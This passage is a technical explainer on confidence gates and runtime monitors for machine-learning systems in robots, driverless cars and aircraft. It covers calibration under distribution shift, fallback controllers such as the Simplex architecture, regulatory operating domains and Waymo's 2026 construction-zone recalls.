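A guarantee holds only if the cases in operation come from the same source as the calibration data. A change in the model's error rate alone can break it. Suppose the gate in the earlier example still catches 90 percent of errors and stops 5 percent of good decisions, but bad weather raises the model's error rate from 1 to 10 percent. The gate now accepts 100 errors and 8,550 good decisions, and the selective risk rises from 0.11 to 1.2 percent. The AUROC could stay the same, because it doesn't depend on how common errors are.

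Patel and Jung found this effect in a detector that locates cars in 3D laser scans. The detector combines four networks, and its gate rejects a detection when the networks disagree about the car's position or have low confidence that a car is there. They chose thresholds under one condition and used them unchanged under another. The table lists four changes in conditions after which the gate accepted too many wrong detections. KITTI is another collection of driving recordings, and they trained a separate detector for it.

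| Change | AUROC | Share of all detections that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI | 0.915 to 0.845 | 34% to 76% |
| Near to far, nuScenes | 0.729 to 0.655 | 19% to 51% |
| Clear weather to rain, nuScenes | 0.844 to 0.856 | 33% to 42% |
| nuScenes to KITTI | 0.749 to 0.905 | 35% to 55% |

An engineer who checked only the AUROC would have missed two problems with the threshold. In rain, the AUROC rose slightly, but the average share of wrong detections among the accepted ones went from 9 to 17 percent, above the 10 percent limit. Between the two collections, the AUROC improved a lot, but the threshold still failed because the scores on KITTI were on a different part of the scale.

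Some thresholds met a limit of 1 percent after a change, but they kept at most 29 percent of the correct detections, and in one case almost none. A gate that refuses everything never makes an error, so a low selective risk means little without the coverage. These results assume that every image is independent. When Patel and Jung treated whole recordings as the independent units instead, only 5 of 240 tests were conclusive, and none showed a threshold failing. The failures are therefore plausible but not proven at the stated confidence.

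Lawal and colleagues tested twelve methods that predict a range meant to contain the true value 95 percent of the time. On data like the training data, the conformal methods' ranges contained it at least 94.6 percent of the time on all seven engineering datasets. Under the largest changes, such as predicting the strength of concrete older than any in the training data, average coverage for the eleven methods that always give an answer fell to between 40 and 75 percent. In another test, models trained on buildings with up to 25 percent glazing had to predict the heating needs of buildings with 40 percent. Two of the models gave the same prediction as for 25 percent, and one conformal method's ranges contained the true value only 4 percent of the time. Calibration had widened that method's ranges by the right amount for buildings like those in the training data.

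One remedy is to weight each calibration case by how much more common such cases are in operation than in the calibration data. Suppose 100 of 1,000 calibration images show night scenes, but half of all driving is at night. Each night image gets a weight of 5 and each day image a weight of 0.56. The cost is a smaller effective sample:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights

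The 1,000 weighted images here provide about as much information as 360 unweighted ones. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) warns that large weights may require a larger calibration set and that capping the weights generally introduces bias.

In Lawal and colleagues' tests, a weighted conformal method did well under moderate changes, with ranges that contained the true value 95 percent of the time. Under the largest changes, it gave no answer in 85 percent of cases. Abstaining is sensible when the calibration data contain nothing similar, but the remaining answers weren't always safe. For old concrete, the method answered 3 percent of cases and was right on only 67 percent of them. Weighting also can't correct for a change in the relation between inputs and answers, as when an engine develops a new kind of fault.

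Patel and Jung recommend testing the threshold again under each new condition. Their test can show that the limit holds, show that it doesn't, or be inconclusive because there is too little data. If the limit fails, engineers can set a separate threshold for that condition, but the car then has to detect the condition. A distance threshold can use the detector's own distance estimate, while a rain threshold needs a rain sensor, which can also be wrong.

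### Repeated checks

A small false alarm rate per decision can add up over a whole trip. A monitor with a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent per step has about a 45 percent chance of raising at least one false alarm in 600 independent steps, by the same calculation as for a minute of images with a competency of 0.999 each. False alarms tend to cluster, as errors do, so the real chance is probably lower.

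To keep the chance of any false alarm in 600 independent steps below 5 percent, the false alarm rate per step must be below about 0.0085 percent. Confirming this rate would take about 35,000 independent steps without a false alarm. Robot monitors with conformal thresholds can avoid needing this much data by treating a whole run as one case and using its highest score. With 19 successful runs, setting the threshold at the highest of their scores limits false alarms to 5 percent of new successful runs, on average. Steps within a run can depend on each other, but the runs must still be exchangeable.

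Repeated checks cause a similar problem. If engineers recalculate a 95 percent bound every week and approve the system the first time it passes, the chance of approving a bad system is higher than 5 percent. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) describes an upper bound on selective risk that remains valid however often engineers check it. The method compares the system's answers on a random sample of recent cases with the correct labels, which someone has to supply during operation.

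### From a gate to a reliability claim

A statement about how often a system will fail in use has to include how often it meets each condition. Suppose a gate has been through enough testing to give these figures:

| Condition | Coverage | Selective risk | Share of driving, summer | Share of driving, winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 97% | 0.05% | 80% | 45% |
| Rain | 85% | 0.3% | 15% | 15% |
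| Night | 60% | 1% | 5% | 40% |

The number of accepted errors per decision is the sum, over the three conditions, of share × coverage × selective risk. In summer, the gate accepts about 11 errors in 10,000 decisions, with 93 percent coverage and a selective risk of 0.11 percent. In winter, the same gate accepts 30 errors in 10,000 decisions, with 80 percent coverage and a selective risk of 0.37 percent.

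Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, apply the same weighting at a much finer scale. Their Reliability Assessment Model divides the possible inputs to a classifier into small cells and calculates

probability of misclassification = Σ (chance that an input falls in the cell) × (error rate in the cell)

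The cells are small enough that all the inputs in one should have the same true class. The model uses operational data to estimate how common each cell is, and tests the classifier on random points inside the cell to estimate the error rate there. It then combines the uncertainties of these estimates into an upper bound. The table gives the results for three artificial datasets, in percent.

| Dataset | Test error | Cells weighted equally | Cells weighted by use |
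|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 1.80 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Sparse data | 8.00 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Dense data | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.52 |

Weighting by use raised the estimate in the main example because the inputs the classifier tended to get wrong were common. But the estimate for the sparse data is only a tenth of the test error, though both should measure the same thing if the test data represent actual use. Dong and colleagues attribute the low figures to the classifiers' robustness, meaning that small changes to an input rarely change the answer. Another likely reason is that many cells contain no labeled data. For these, the method treats the classifier's most common answer as correct, so a cell where the classifier is always wrong counts as having no errors. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption, but the upper bound for the sparse data, 0.832 percent, doesn't account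 for the possibility that it is false.

Images have too many possible cells to test every one, so Dong and colleagues compress the images and test a random sample of cells. They tried this on a simulated underwater vehicle and a real ground robot. They also use fault trees, diagrams of how part failures can combine to cause an accident, to work out what misclassification rate the whole vehicle can tolerate.

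*A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, Karamadian and colleagues, 2023) averages five scores, including accuracy, calibration and resistance to attack. The average is useful for comparing models, but it isn't a failure rate. It also gives resistance to attack the same weight whether or not the system is likely to face attackers.

If nobody knows the future mix of conditions, engineers can require the gate to meet the limit in each condition separately. The overall selective risk then can't be higher than the risk in the worst condition, as long as each condition stays the same as in the tests. For the gate in the table, that upper bound is 1 percent. To claim 0.1 percent for any mix, engineers would need to set a stricter threshold at night and observe about 3,000 independent accepted night decisions without an error. At the present night coverage of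 60 percent, that means collecting and labeling about 5,000 night cases, and the stricter threshold would require more.

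## What a system does when its competency is low

A threshold determines when a system should stop relying on its model. The system must then do something else, and a poor choice can lose the benefit of a good competency score. Pohland and Tomlin show this in trials comparing six planners on the same simulated lunar vehicle. Five of the planners used PaRCE scores, in different ways.

### Six ways to drive around an astronaut

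The vehicle's classifier had learned to recognize types of lunar ground, such as smooth terrain and crater edges, from images that contained no people or equipment. In the trials, the vehicle had to drive past an astronaut, up to a habitat, and around or between two sets of ladders. Each planner attempted each of five routes ten times, so one run is 2 percent of its total.

All six planners sample 128 sequences of speed and steering commands for the next six seconds, predict the path each would produce, and drop any path that leaves the camera's view. They normally take the path that best approaches and faces the goal. Five of them respond when a competency score falls below 0.8.

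| Scores used | Response to a low score |
|---|---|
| None | No response |
| Whole image | Back up for one second, then turn for one second |
| Regions, turning | Back up and turn away if a region near the vehicle has a low score |
| Both, turning | The same, but only if the whole image also has a low score |
| Regions, choosing paths | Discard every path that crosses a low-scoring region and take the best of the rest |
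| Both, choosing paths | The same, but only if the whole image also has a low score |

The planners that choose paths make the vehicle back up and turn only if no safe path is left. In the results below, a run counts as reaching the goal even if the vehicle hit something on the way. The last two columns are averages of the results Pohland and Tomlin give for each route, and some of these averages differ from the figures in their summary.

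| Scores used | Reached goal, summary | Collision, summary | Reached goal, by route | Collision, by route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 70% | 62% | 70% |
| Whole image | 10% | 4% | 10% | 4% |
| Regions, turning | 90% | 10% | 84% | 8% |
| Both, turning | 88% | 2% | 76% | 10% |
| Regions, choosing paths | 88% | 8% | 92% | 16% |
| Both, choosing paths | 100% | 4% | 92% | 14% |

The whole-image gate prevented nearly all collisions, but the vehicle ran out of time in 90 percent of runs. An astronaut at the edge of the image can lower the score even when the ground ahead is clear, so the vehicle backs up and turns when it could have driven on. On the route to the habitat, the destination itself was unfamiliar, and the planner with the whole-image gate never arrived. The planner without scores reached the habitat in all ten runs without a collision.

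Regional scores help because they let the vehicle avoid the astronaut and still use the rest of the ground. Turning away was often enough, but not on the route between the ladders, where both sides of the gap had low scores. The turning planner that used both kinds of score failed all ten attempts there, while the planner that used the same scores to choose a path succeeded in nine.

According to the paper's summary, this last planner reached the goal in every run and had collisions in 4 percent of them. The results by route instead show it reaching the goal in 92 percent of runs and having collisions in 14 percent, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Either way, it had far fewer collisions than the planner without scores. It is less clear whether it was as safe as the whole-image gate. Two collisions in 50 runs are compatible with a true rate from 0.5 to 14 percent, so there were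 too few runs to rank the planners with low collision rates.

Pohland and Tomlin give two reasons for the remaining collisions. The camera has a narrow view and the vehicle has no visual memory, so it can hit an obstacle that has just left the picture. Errors in the scores also affect the choice of path. Pohland and Tomlin suggest having the vehicle remember the scores of nearby regions. This could also make backing up safer, since the forward-facing camera can't see the ground behind.

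Computing regional scores took about 0.42 seconds per image in these tests. The vehicle travels at most 0.8 meters per second, so it covers up to about 30 centimeters in that time. A car at 20 meters per second would cover more than 8 meters.

### Switching to a simpler controller

The lunar vehicle keeps using the same perception model after a low score. Another option is to hand control to simpler software that engineers understand well. In 2001, Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, proposed a general design for this called the Simplex architecture. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system is as safe as one and has the features of the other.

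In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha illustrates the idea with two programs that sort a list. One is fast but too complex to verify, and the other is slow but proven correct. The system runs the fast program, checks that its output is in order, and uses the slow program if the check fails or the fast program runs out of time. A separate verified component prevents the fast program from adding, deleting or changing items. With both safeguards, the result is always correct, even if the fast program is faulty.

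A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list, because often nobody can say whether it is correct. Simplex therefore checks the state the command would lead to. If the simple controller could still keep the system stable from there, Simplex allows the command, even if it isn't the best. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over.

For example, suppose a car's backup is to brake at 5 meters per second squared. At 20 meters per second, the car needs 40 meters to stop, plus 10 meters if switching to the backup takes half a second. The complex controller can drive without restriction while at least 50 meters of road are clear, but with any less, the backup can't stop the car in time.

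Sha cites the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller is complex and gives the best performance. Its simpler secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years. While the normal controller is in use, the aircraft should stay in conditions where the secondary controller could keep it stable. Engineers must also verify that faults in the normal controller's software can't corrupt the secondary controller, and that the secondary controller always runs on time.

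Engineers call this kind of protection runtime assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, a system that prevents aircraft from flying into the ground. Its backup is a fixed maneuver in which the aircraft rolls and then pulls up.

The backup can sometimes be complex. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace advance proof of the backup controller's safety with checks during operation. The system can keep a safe trajectory in reserve and return to it if it can't find a new one. In one of their case studies, neural network controllers provably prevented collisions within groups of F-16 aircraft, even though they sometimes gave unsafe commands.

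These checks require reliable information about the aircraft or car and its surroundings. If the car in the braking example gets its distances from the network that fails at night, it may calculate that it has 50 clear meters when it has 35. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) raises the related question of whether engineers can make the monitor and backup easier to verify than the network they protect. In its demonstration, a neural network estimates the position of the runway or taxiway centerline from camera images to steer an aircraft on the ground. Several different monitors based on conventional algorithms are meant to keep the aircraft on the pavement without stopping it unnecessarily on the runway.

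A safe fallback can also leave a vehicle unable to finish its task, as the whole-image gate did on the moon. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore checks whether the car could still pass its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget after carrying out a command.

### Choosing another model

When a system has several models, a low competency score for one can be a reason to use another. McFadden (2025), in *Competence Measure Enhanced Ensemble Learning Voting Schemes*, tested this with two classifiers that predict from a US health survey whether a person has diabetes or prediabetes. One used ten survey answers and the other used five. If the classifiers agreed, the system gave their shared prediction. If they disagreed and only one had an ALICE score that met its threshold, the system gave that classifier's prediction.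 If both or neither met their thresholds, it gave the more confident prediction.

The classifiers disagreed on 4,341 of 76,411 test cases, or 5.7 percent. McFadden found that the method had higher true positive and true negative rates than always taking the more confident answer. But the choice of classifier can't change the answer in the other 94.3 percent, including cases where both are wrong. A more demanding test would compare the method with using the better classifier for every case, since one of the two had better rates for both groups of people.

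The two classifiers were probably too similar to gain much from switching. McFadden trained each on 60 percent of the data and reserved 30 percent for testing, so the two training sets shared at least five sixths of their examples. Switching should help more when the models have different strengths, such as a daytime camera network and a thermal camera network. McFadden inspected the scores and set the thresholds by judgment at 0.5 and 0.2, because the two classifiers' scores had very different distributions.

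### Calling a slower, stronger system

A stronger model is often slower or more expensive, so it makes sense to use it only when the ordinary one is likely to fail. *Calibrating World Action Models* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to robots that run on world action models, which generate movements and also model how the scene will change. The stronger system is an agent based on GPT-6 Astra. It uses color and depth images to estimate where objects are, then performs actions such as grasping and placing.

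Before each short sequence of movements, a small added component uses the robot's internal features to estimate the probability that the robot will complete the task. This takes 1.6 milliseconds and doesn't change the planned movements. If the probability falls below a threshold, the agent takes over from the robot's current position. The agent hands back control when the probability rises above a second threshold, 0.05 higher, so that small fluctuations don't cause constant switching.

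The table gives results for one model, Fast-WAM, on 50 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. The success rate for random calls is calculated from the published reduction in failures.

| Who controls the robot | Success | Time per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM alone | 39.8% | 16.8 s |
| Agent for 30% of movement sequences, chosen at random | About 50% | Not reported |
| Agent for 30%, chosen by estimated success | 74.5% | 31.4 s |
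| Agent alone | 88.4% | 94.6 s |

The comparison with random calls isolates the value of the score because both methods use the same agent for the same share of the work. Using the score to choose when to call the agent added about 25 points. The score missed 13.8 percent of failures, compared with 33.6 percent for SAFE, the monitor described earlier. On a real robot arm, using the agent for 30 percent of movement sequences raised success from 44 to 82 percent over 150 trials.

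The agent's interventions also provide training data for situations where the robot is weak. Li, Han and colleagues used them to train a second version of the robot's policy. Using this version all the time raised success on hard tasks by 42.7 points but lowered it by 24.6 points on tasks the robot had already mastered. When they used the competency estimate to choose between the old and new versions, success rose by 39.3 points on hard tasks and fell by only 0.4 on mastered ones. This is stronger evidence for switching models than the diabetes test, and the switching required no calls to the agent during operation.

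However, an arm above a table can usually wait for a slow agent without danger, while a moving car can't.

### Asking a person

A person can often handle situations that no available model can, but needs time to take over. A driver must look up, understand the situation, take the wheel and choose an action. In driving simulators, this typically takes several seconds, and longer if the driver was doing something else. Steering smoothly again can take even longer. At 30 meters per second, a car travels 150 meters in five seconds. An alert just before impact, as in some of the Tesla crashes that NHTSA reviewed, leaves the driver too little time to take over.

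Another problem is that people tend to ignore alarms that are usually false, or respond to them more slowly. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect. The gate in the earlier example, which refuses 585 of 10,000 decisions, would call a person about 210 times an hour if the system made one decision a second, and the model would have been right in 85 percent of those cases.

Improving the model can make its alarms less reliable. Suppose the model errs once in 10,000 decisions, and the monitor catches 90 percent of errors and raises false alarms on 0.1 percent of good decisions. For every 10,000 decisions, the monitor raises an average of 0.9 justified alarms and 10 false ones, so only about one alarm in twelve is justified. Making alarms very rare doesn't solve the problem either, because people are poor at watching a system that almost never requires them to act.

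A remote operator can supervise several vehicles, but a vehicle may then have to wait for help. Suppose 15 cars each call twice an hour and each call takes 1.5 minutes on average. The operator is busy for 45 minutes an hour. If calls arrive at random and their lengths are exponentially distributed, the average wait for the operator is 4.5 minutes. With 18 cars, it is 13.5 minutes. Each car therefore needs a way to stop safely on its own, which rules for driverless cars may also require.

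### When a gate makes a system safer

The fallback has to be safe in the system's current state. In the earlier example with 10,000 decisions, the gate is worth using only if an error is more than 6.5 times as harmful as a refusal. Stopping a car on an empty street may well meet this condition, but stopping in fast traffic may not. If stopping there did half as much harm as an error, the car would be safer without the gate.

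*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) describes a case in which refusing a good answer is itself dangerous. A drone that has lost track of its position must land in a city. A network labels a low-resolution image of the ground and proposes landing zones without roads or buildings. A monitor then checks each zone at full resolution and rejects any that appears to contain a road or building. If no zone is left, the drone cuts its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is.

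The monitor removed 80.5 percent of the hazard when measured by the safety of the zones it accepted and rejected, but only 34 percent when measured by where the drone finally landed. The first measure does not account for what happens after the monitor rejects a good zone, when the drone may have to land in a worse one or use its parachute.

The alarm also has to come early enough. If a problem begins while a car is heading toward an obstacle, the car can stop in time only if

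distance to the obstacle > speed × (detection delay + switching time) + braking distance

For the braking car at 20 meters per second, the right-hand side is 50 meters even with no detection delay, so the alarm must come at least 2.5 seconds before the car would reach the obstacle. If a driver needs five seconds to react before braking, the distance is 140 meters and the alarm must come at least seven seconds before. Many of the robot monitors described earlier raise their alarms after a failure has begun. Such an alarm can stop a robot from repeating a failed grasp, but it comes too late if the robot has already dropped a glass.

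Finally, the monitor must not fail on the same inputs as the model. If both fail in fog, for example, most undetected errors will occur in fog, even when their overall rate looks low.

Dario and colleagues' runway tests show that the risk of shared failures depends on the conditions. On ordinary images, their position, novelty and error monitors together caught 48 percent of the network's errors. They would have caught 51 percent if their catches had been independent, so they overlapped only slightly more than chance would predict.

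On the noisiest images, the error monitor missed nearly all the errors because the noise also disturbed the internal values it reads. On brighter images, the network's error rate rose from 28 to 45 and then 61 percent, but the share of errors the monitor caught also rose, from 23 to 34 percent. Whether a monitor fails along with its model can therefore depend on how the images change, so engineers have to test each kind of change they expect.

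Separate sensors reduce the risk of shared failures. Dario and colleagues' position monitor would use satellite navigation and motion sensors, so noise in the camera image wouldn't affect it. But it couldn't detect that noise either, so monitors that check images are still needed alongside it.

### Measuring the whole system

Guerin and colleagues propose three measures of a monitor's effect on the system around it:

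hazard removed = average of (safety with the monitor − safety without it)

hazard left = average of (safety with a perfect model − safety with the monitor)

availability lost = average of (mission progress without the monitor − progress with it)

Safety gain is the hazard that a monitor removes, residual hazard is the hazard that remains, and availability cost is the availability lost to needless refusals. The first two add up to the hazard without a monitor. In the simplest version, every error is equally dangerous and every needless refusal reduces availability by the same amount. The gate in the example with 10,000 decisions then has a safety gain of 0.009, a residual hazard of 0.001 and an availability cost of 0.0495. Unlike coverage and selective risk, these measures can include any harm that a wrong refusal might cause.

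The results depend heavily on what counts as safety and progress. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car driving in a city as a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars. A monitor stopped the car if the image lost contrast or if detected objects appeared implausibly from one frame to the next. They ran 53 simulations with faults such as smoke, glare and missing pixels.

| What they counted | Hazard removed | Hazard left | Availability lost |
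|---|---|---|---|
| Detection errors in single images | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Collisions and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor caught three quarters of the errors on single images with little downside, but when it was used to stop the car, it prevented only about four of eight collisions and reduced driving time by 80 percentage points. One reason for the difference is that the car stayed stopped after an alarm, so one false alarm early in a run eliminated all the remaining driving time. A car that could check again and continue would lose much less driving time.

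*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* describes the general procedure of replaying the same scenarios with and without the monitor, which gives a fair comparison but usually requires a simulator. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies the three measures to a monitor for a car's perception system, and notes that a perception system that worked reliably in its approved conditions wouldn't need a monitor.

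The measures also help in deciding whether to add another monitor. In Dario and colleagues' tests, the error monitor alone refused 1.7 good images for each error it caught. The position and error monitors together left a hazard of 0.127 and reduced availability by 0.203. Adding the novelty monitor lowered the hazard to 0.105 but raised the loss of availability to 0.311, so the system refused nearly five more good images for each additional error it caught. Adding that monitor could be worthwhile if the aircraft can easily switch to another landing aid, but may not be if each refusal means flying another approach.

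For the lunar vehicle, we can treat collisions as the hazard and reaching the goal as progress. These figures are in percentage points and assume that a perfect model would never collide with anything.

| Planner | Hazard removed | Hazard left | Availability lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-image gate | 66 | 4 | 52 |
| Both scores, choosing paths, summary | 66 | 4 | −38 |
| Both scores, choosing paths, by route | 56 | 14 | −30 |

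The negative values mean that the vehicle reached its goal more often with the scores than without them. A monitor that can only stop the system can't produce this improvement, because stopping never adds progress that the system would otherwise have missed. To improve, the system has to find another way to do the task. Guerin and colleagues caution that such results hold only for one model in one application, so engineers have to measure again when either changes.

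## Operating limits in driverless cars and aircraft

Before a driverless taxi takes passengers, its manufacturer has to decide where and in what conditions it may drive. For example, the taxi might be allowed on mapped city streets by day and night, in dry weather or light rain, but not in snow. Engineers call these operating conditions the operational design domain. SAE J3016, a standard from the engineering association SAE International, defines it as the conditions in which a driving system is specifically designed to function, including limits on weather, geography and time of day.

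The system may operate only while every condition listed in the domain holds. The domain can also have legal force. California's rules for driverless cars, for example, require a manufacturer to declare the domain and certify that the car can't drive itself outside it.

### A fixed list and a changing score

| | Operational design domain | Competency score |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what sets it | The manufacturer, often with a regulator | Software, from the current input or task |
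| When it changes | When someone revises the list | From one moment to the next |
| What it depends on | Broad conditions, such as road type and weather | The particular image, plan or situation |
| Typical mistake | Allows a hard case in approved conditions, or forbids an easy one outside them | Gives a high score to a wrong answer, or a low score to a right one |

A driverless car can fail to detect a cyclist against a low sun, even on an approved street in approved weather. The same car might drive safely on an empty road with a dusting of snow, even though it isn't approved to drive in those conditions.

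A broad limit can rule out many correct decisions along with the errors. In the earlier example of a gate in winter, the gate accepts about 30 errors in 10,000 decisions, 24 of them at night. Keeping the car parked at night would reduce the errors to 6, but it would also rule out 2,400 decisions that the gate would have accepted, of which 2,376 would have been right.

A list of operating limits is still useful because people can check it before a trip, and a regulator can enforce it without examining the software. It also defines the conditions that the manufacturer's test results should cover. A competency score can then account for differences between cases within those limits.

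However, the car has to detect when a condition on the list stops holding. It can identify a freeway from a map, but checking for heavy rain requires a sensor and a definition of "heavy". The learned models of operating conditions described earlier could help, though they can also misclassify a scene.

### Leaving the approved conditions

In SAE J3016, the fallback is the response to leaving the domain or to a serious fault. Its aim is a "minimal risk condition," in which the vehicle has come to a stable stop and is less likely to crash than if it had continued. At level 3 of the standard's automation scale, the system prompts a person to take over. At level 4, which includes driverless taxis, the system must be able to reach the minimal risk condition by itself. The standard defines these terms but imposes no requirements, such as a minimum probability of success or a confidence score.

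UN Regulation No. 157 sets requirements for cars that keep their lane on motorways while a driver remains available. If the car can predict that its approved conditions will end, such as at a motorway exit, it must alert the driver early enough that it could still stop before that point if the driver doesn't respond. It must wait at least 10 seconds after the alert before it begins stopping, and it should normally brake at no more than 4 meters per second squared. At 130 km/h, the car travels 361 meters in those 10 seconds and another 163 while braking at that limit, so the alert has to come at least 524 meters before the exit.

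When the car can't foresee an event, it must give the alert once it detects the event. The regulation's examples include road construction and an approaching emergency vehicle. This requirement doesn't help when a car drives into a construction zone without recognizing it.

The UN has since adopted rules for cars that need no driver. Its vehicle regulation forum approved them on June 24, 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). They take effect in late July, according to ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of two regulations because the UN makes vehicle rules under two treaties. Countries in one treaty recognize each other's vehicle approvals. Countries in the other, including the United States and China, agree on technical rules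 and then put them into national law.

Both regulations rely on a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to sell. The manufacturer must test the system in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and show that it can perform the whole driving task safely, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). UN News (2026) adds that manufacturers must have audited safety management and keep monitoring and reporting performance after the cars are on the road.

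These rules leave much of the choice of evidence to the manufacturer. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. The law firm Sidley notes that the draft set no single performance threshold. A manufacturer could include a measured competency in its evidence, such as an upper bound on the error rate in rain, but none of these accounts describes a requirement to calculate a confidence for each decision.

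In May, the drafters also changed the wording on safe stopping in one table, replacing "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition," according to GlobalAutoRegs. The new term is arguably more accurate, since a car that stops in a traffic lane reduces one risk but may create another.

The FIA, which represents motoring clubs, welcomed the UN rules on automated driving in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), but called them a beginning and not "the definitive validation of this technology".

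### Learned components in aircraft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) comes closer to asking for a competency score. Its machine learning guidance, the second issue of which appeared in 2024, distinguishes between the operating conditions for the whole system, called the operational domain, and those for the learned component inside it, called the operational design domain. For a camera-based landing aid, the operational domain might list airports, weather and approach paths. The operational design domain would translate these into factors that affect the network, such as image brightness and the runway's size in the image.

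Under the guidance, developers should build in a check that inputs stay within the component's domain, in both range and distribution. They should also provide a level of confidence in the output, based on measurements or an estimate of uncertainty, and check that it stays within specified limits. These are the parts of a runtime gate, but the guidance does not set one threshold for every application.

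This guidance is not yet binding law. *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, EASA's plan for turning it into rules, builds on the 2024 guidance and links the work to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace (2025) reports that the agency opened its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, to public comment for three months and planned a second for 2026 that would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. In a 2026 paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization, EASA says it expects evidence that a system works safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain," including evidence from performance monitoring.

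Translating the operating domain of the whole system into one for its learned component is difficult. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on deriving requirements for the learned component from assumptions about the whole system. If a developer lists "light fog" among the aircraft's approved conditions but never works out how it affects the camera image, the aircraft can be within those conditions while the network is far outside its own operating domain.

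Staying within a position limit is also weak evidence that a network is right. On ordinary images in Dario and colleagues' runway tests, adding the position monitor to the error monitor refused nearly four more good images for each additional error caught. Refusing images at random would have refused about four and a half good images per error caught. The position check may still be necessary, because tests on the approved approach provide little evidence about performance on images from anywhere else, but it can't replace a score for each image.

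### Waymo and closed freeway lanes

Throughout 2026, cars from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, repeatedly drove into sections of freeway construction zones that road crews had closed. Freeways were among the cars' approved roads in five areas.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | In six events in Phoenix, cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones |
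| May 18 | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction |
| June 16 to 29 | Waymo updated the software, and began returning to freeways on June 25 |
| October 1 to November 6 | Eight more closed-lane events |
| November 9 | Three more closed-lane events |
| November 11 | California barred the cars from its freeways |
| November 19 | Waymo filed a new recall for closed freeway lanes, with no software fix ready |

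The entries up to June come from Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles. According to Waymo, the cars behaved this way because they wrongly put avoiding other freeway hazards first, failed "to recognize the construction zone," or both. The company did not publish how often each occurred or what in the software was responsible. The report doesn't mention a confidence or competency score, so nobody outside Waymo can tell whether the cars had any internal sign that something was wrong.

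The June update was meant to improve recognition of construction zones, give them a higher priority than other hazards, and slow a car that detects it may be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures better and to let remote staff help more if a car entered one. Identifying a planned closure in advance in effect removes that stretch of road from the approved domain, so the car doesn't have to recognize the cones, but this doesn't help with unreported closures.

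*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the autumn figures from the new recall documents, which cover 4,488 vehicles. It is unclear whether the June update helped, because Waymo's figures don't include how many closures the cars encountered. Eleven events in about six weeks could be better or worse than before, depending on that number.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) concluded that the update was not enough. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the department called Waymo's driverless freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" because of "recurring incursions" into zones with workers and equipment. The department cited three cars that entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame and one that appeared to try to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. The date of the Burlingame incident is uncertain.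 Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* gives November 5, but KQED's account places it in the following week, which would fit the three events that Waymo listed for November 9.

Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets too. It told Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, that it did so to "evaluate our performance." It called the episodes "largely isolated incidents," according to Potter, and continued to test on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel. Its city rides continued.

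The ban stops every freeway trip to prevent a small number of dangerous ones, but it works even if the car recognizes nothing unusual, because a map shows which roads are freeways. A competency score that fell reliably at closures would let the car keep using freeways and stop only when necessary, but no published evidence shows that Waymo has one.

### Detecting a problem and responding to it

In another recall, Waymo's cars could detect a flooded lane that might be impassable on a faster road and slow down without stopping, as the company explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Besides detecting the flooding, the cars needed a rule to stop or take another route when a lane might be impassable. As a temporary remedy, Waymo narrowed the weather conditions in which the cars could operate, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded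 Roadway* (2026), again replacing a decision in the car with a broader limit from outside.

A car can also lose the information it was acting on. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Waymo's second November recall followed a collision in which a car was obeying a police officer's directions at an intersection until something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Waymo had finished updating the software for this on November 6. A list of approved roads and weather would not catch the problem, because the intersection is still in the approved domain when the car can't see the officer.

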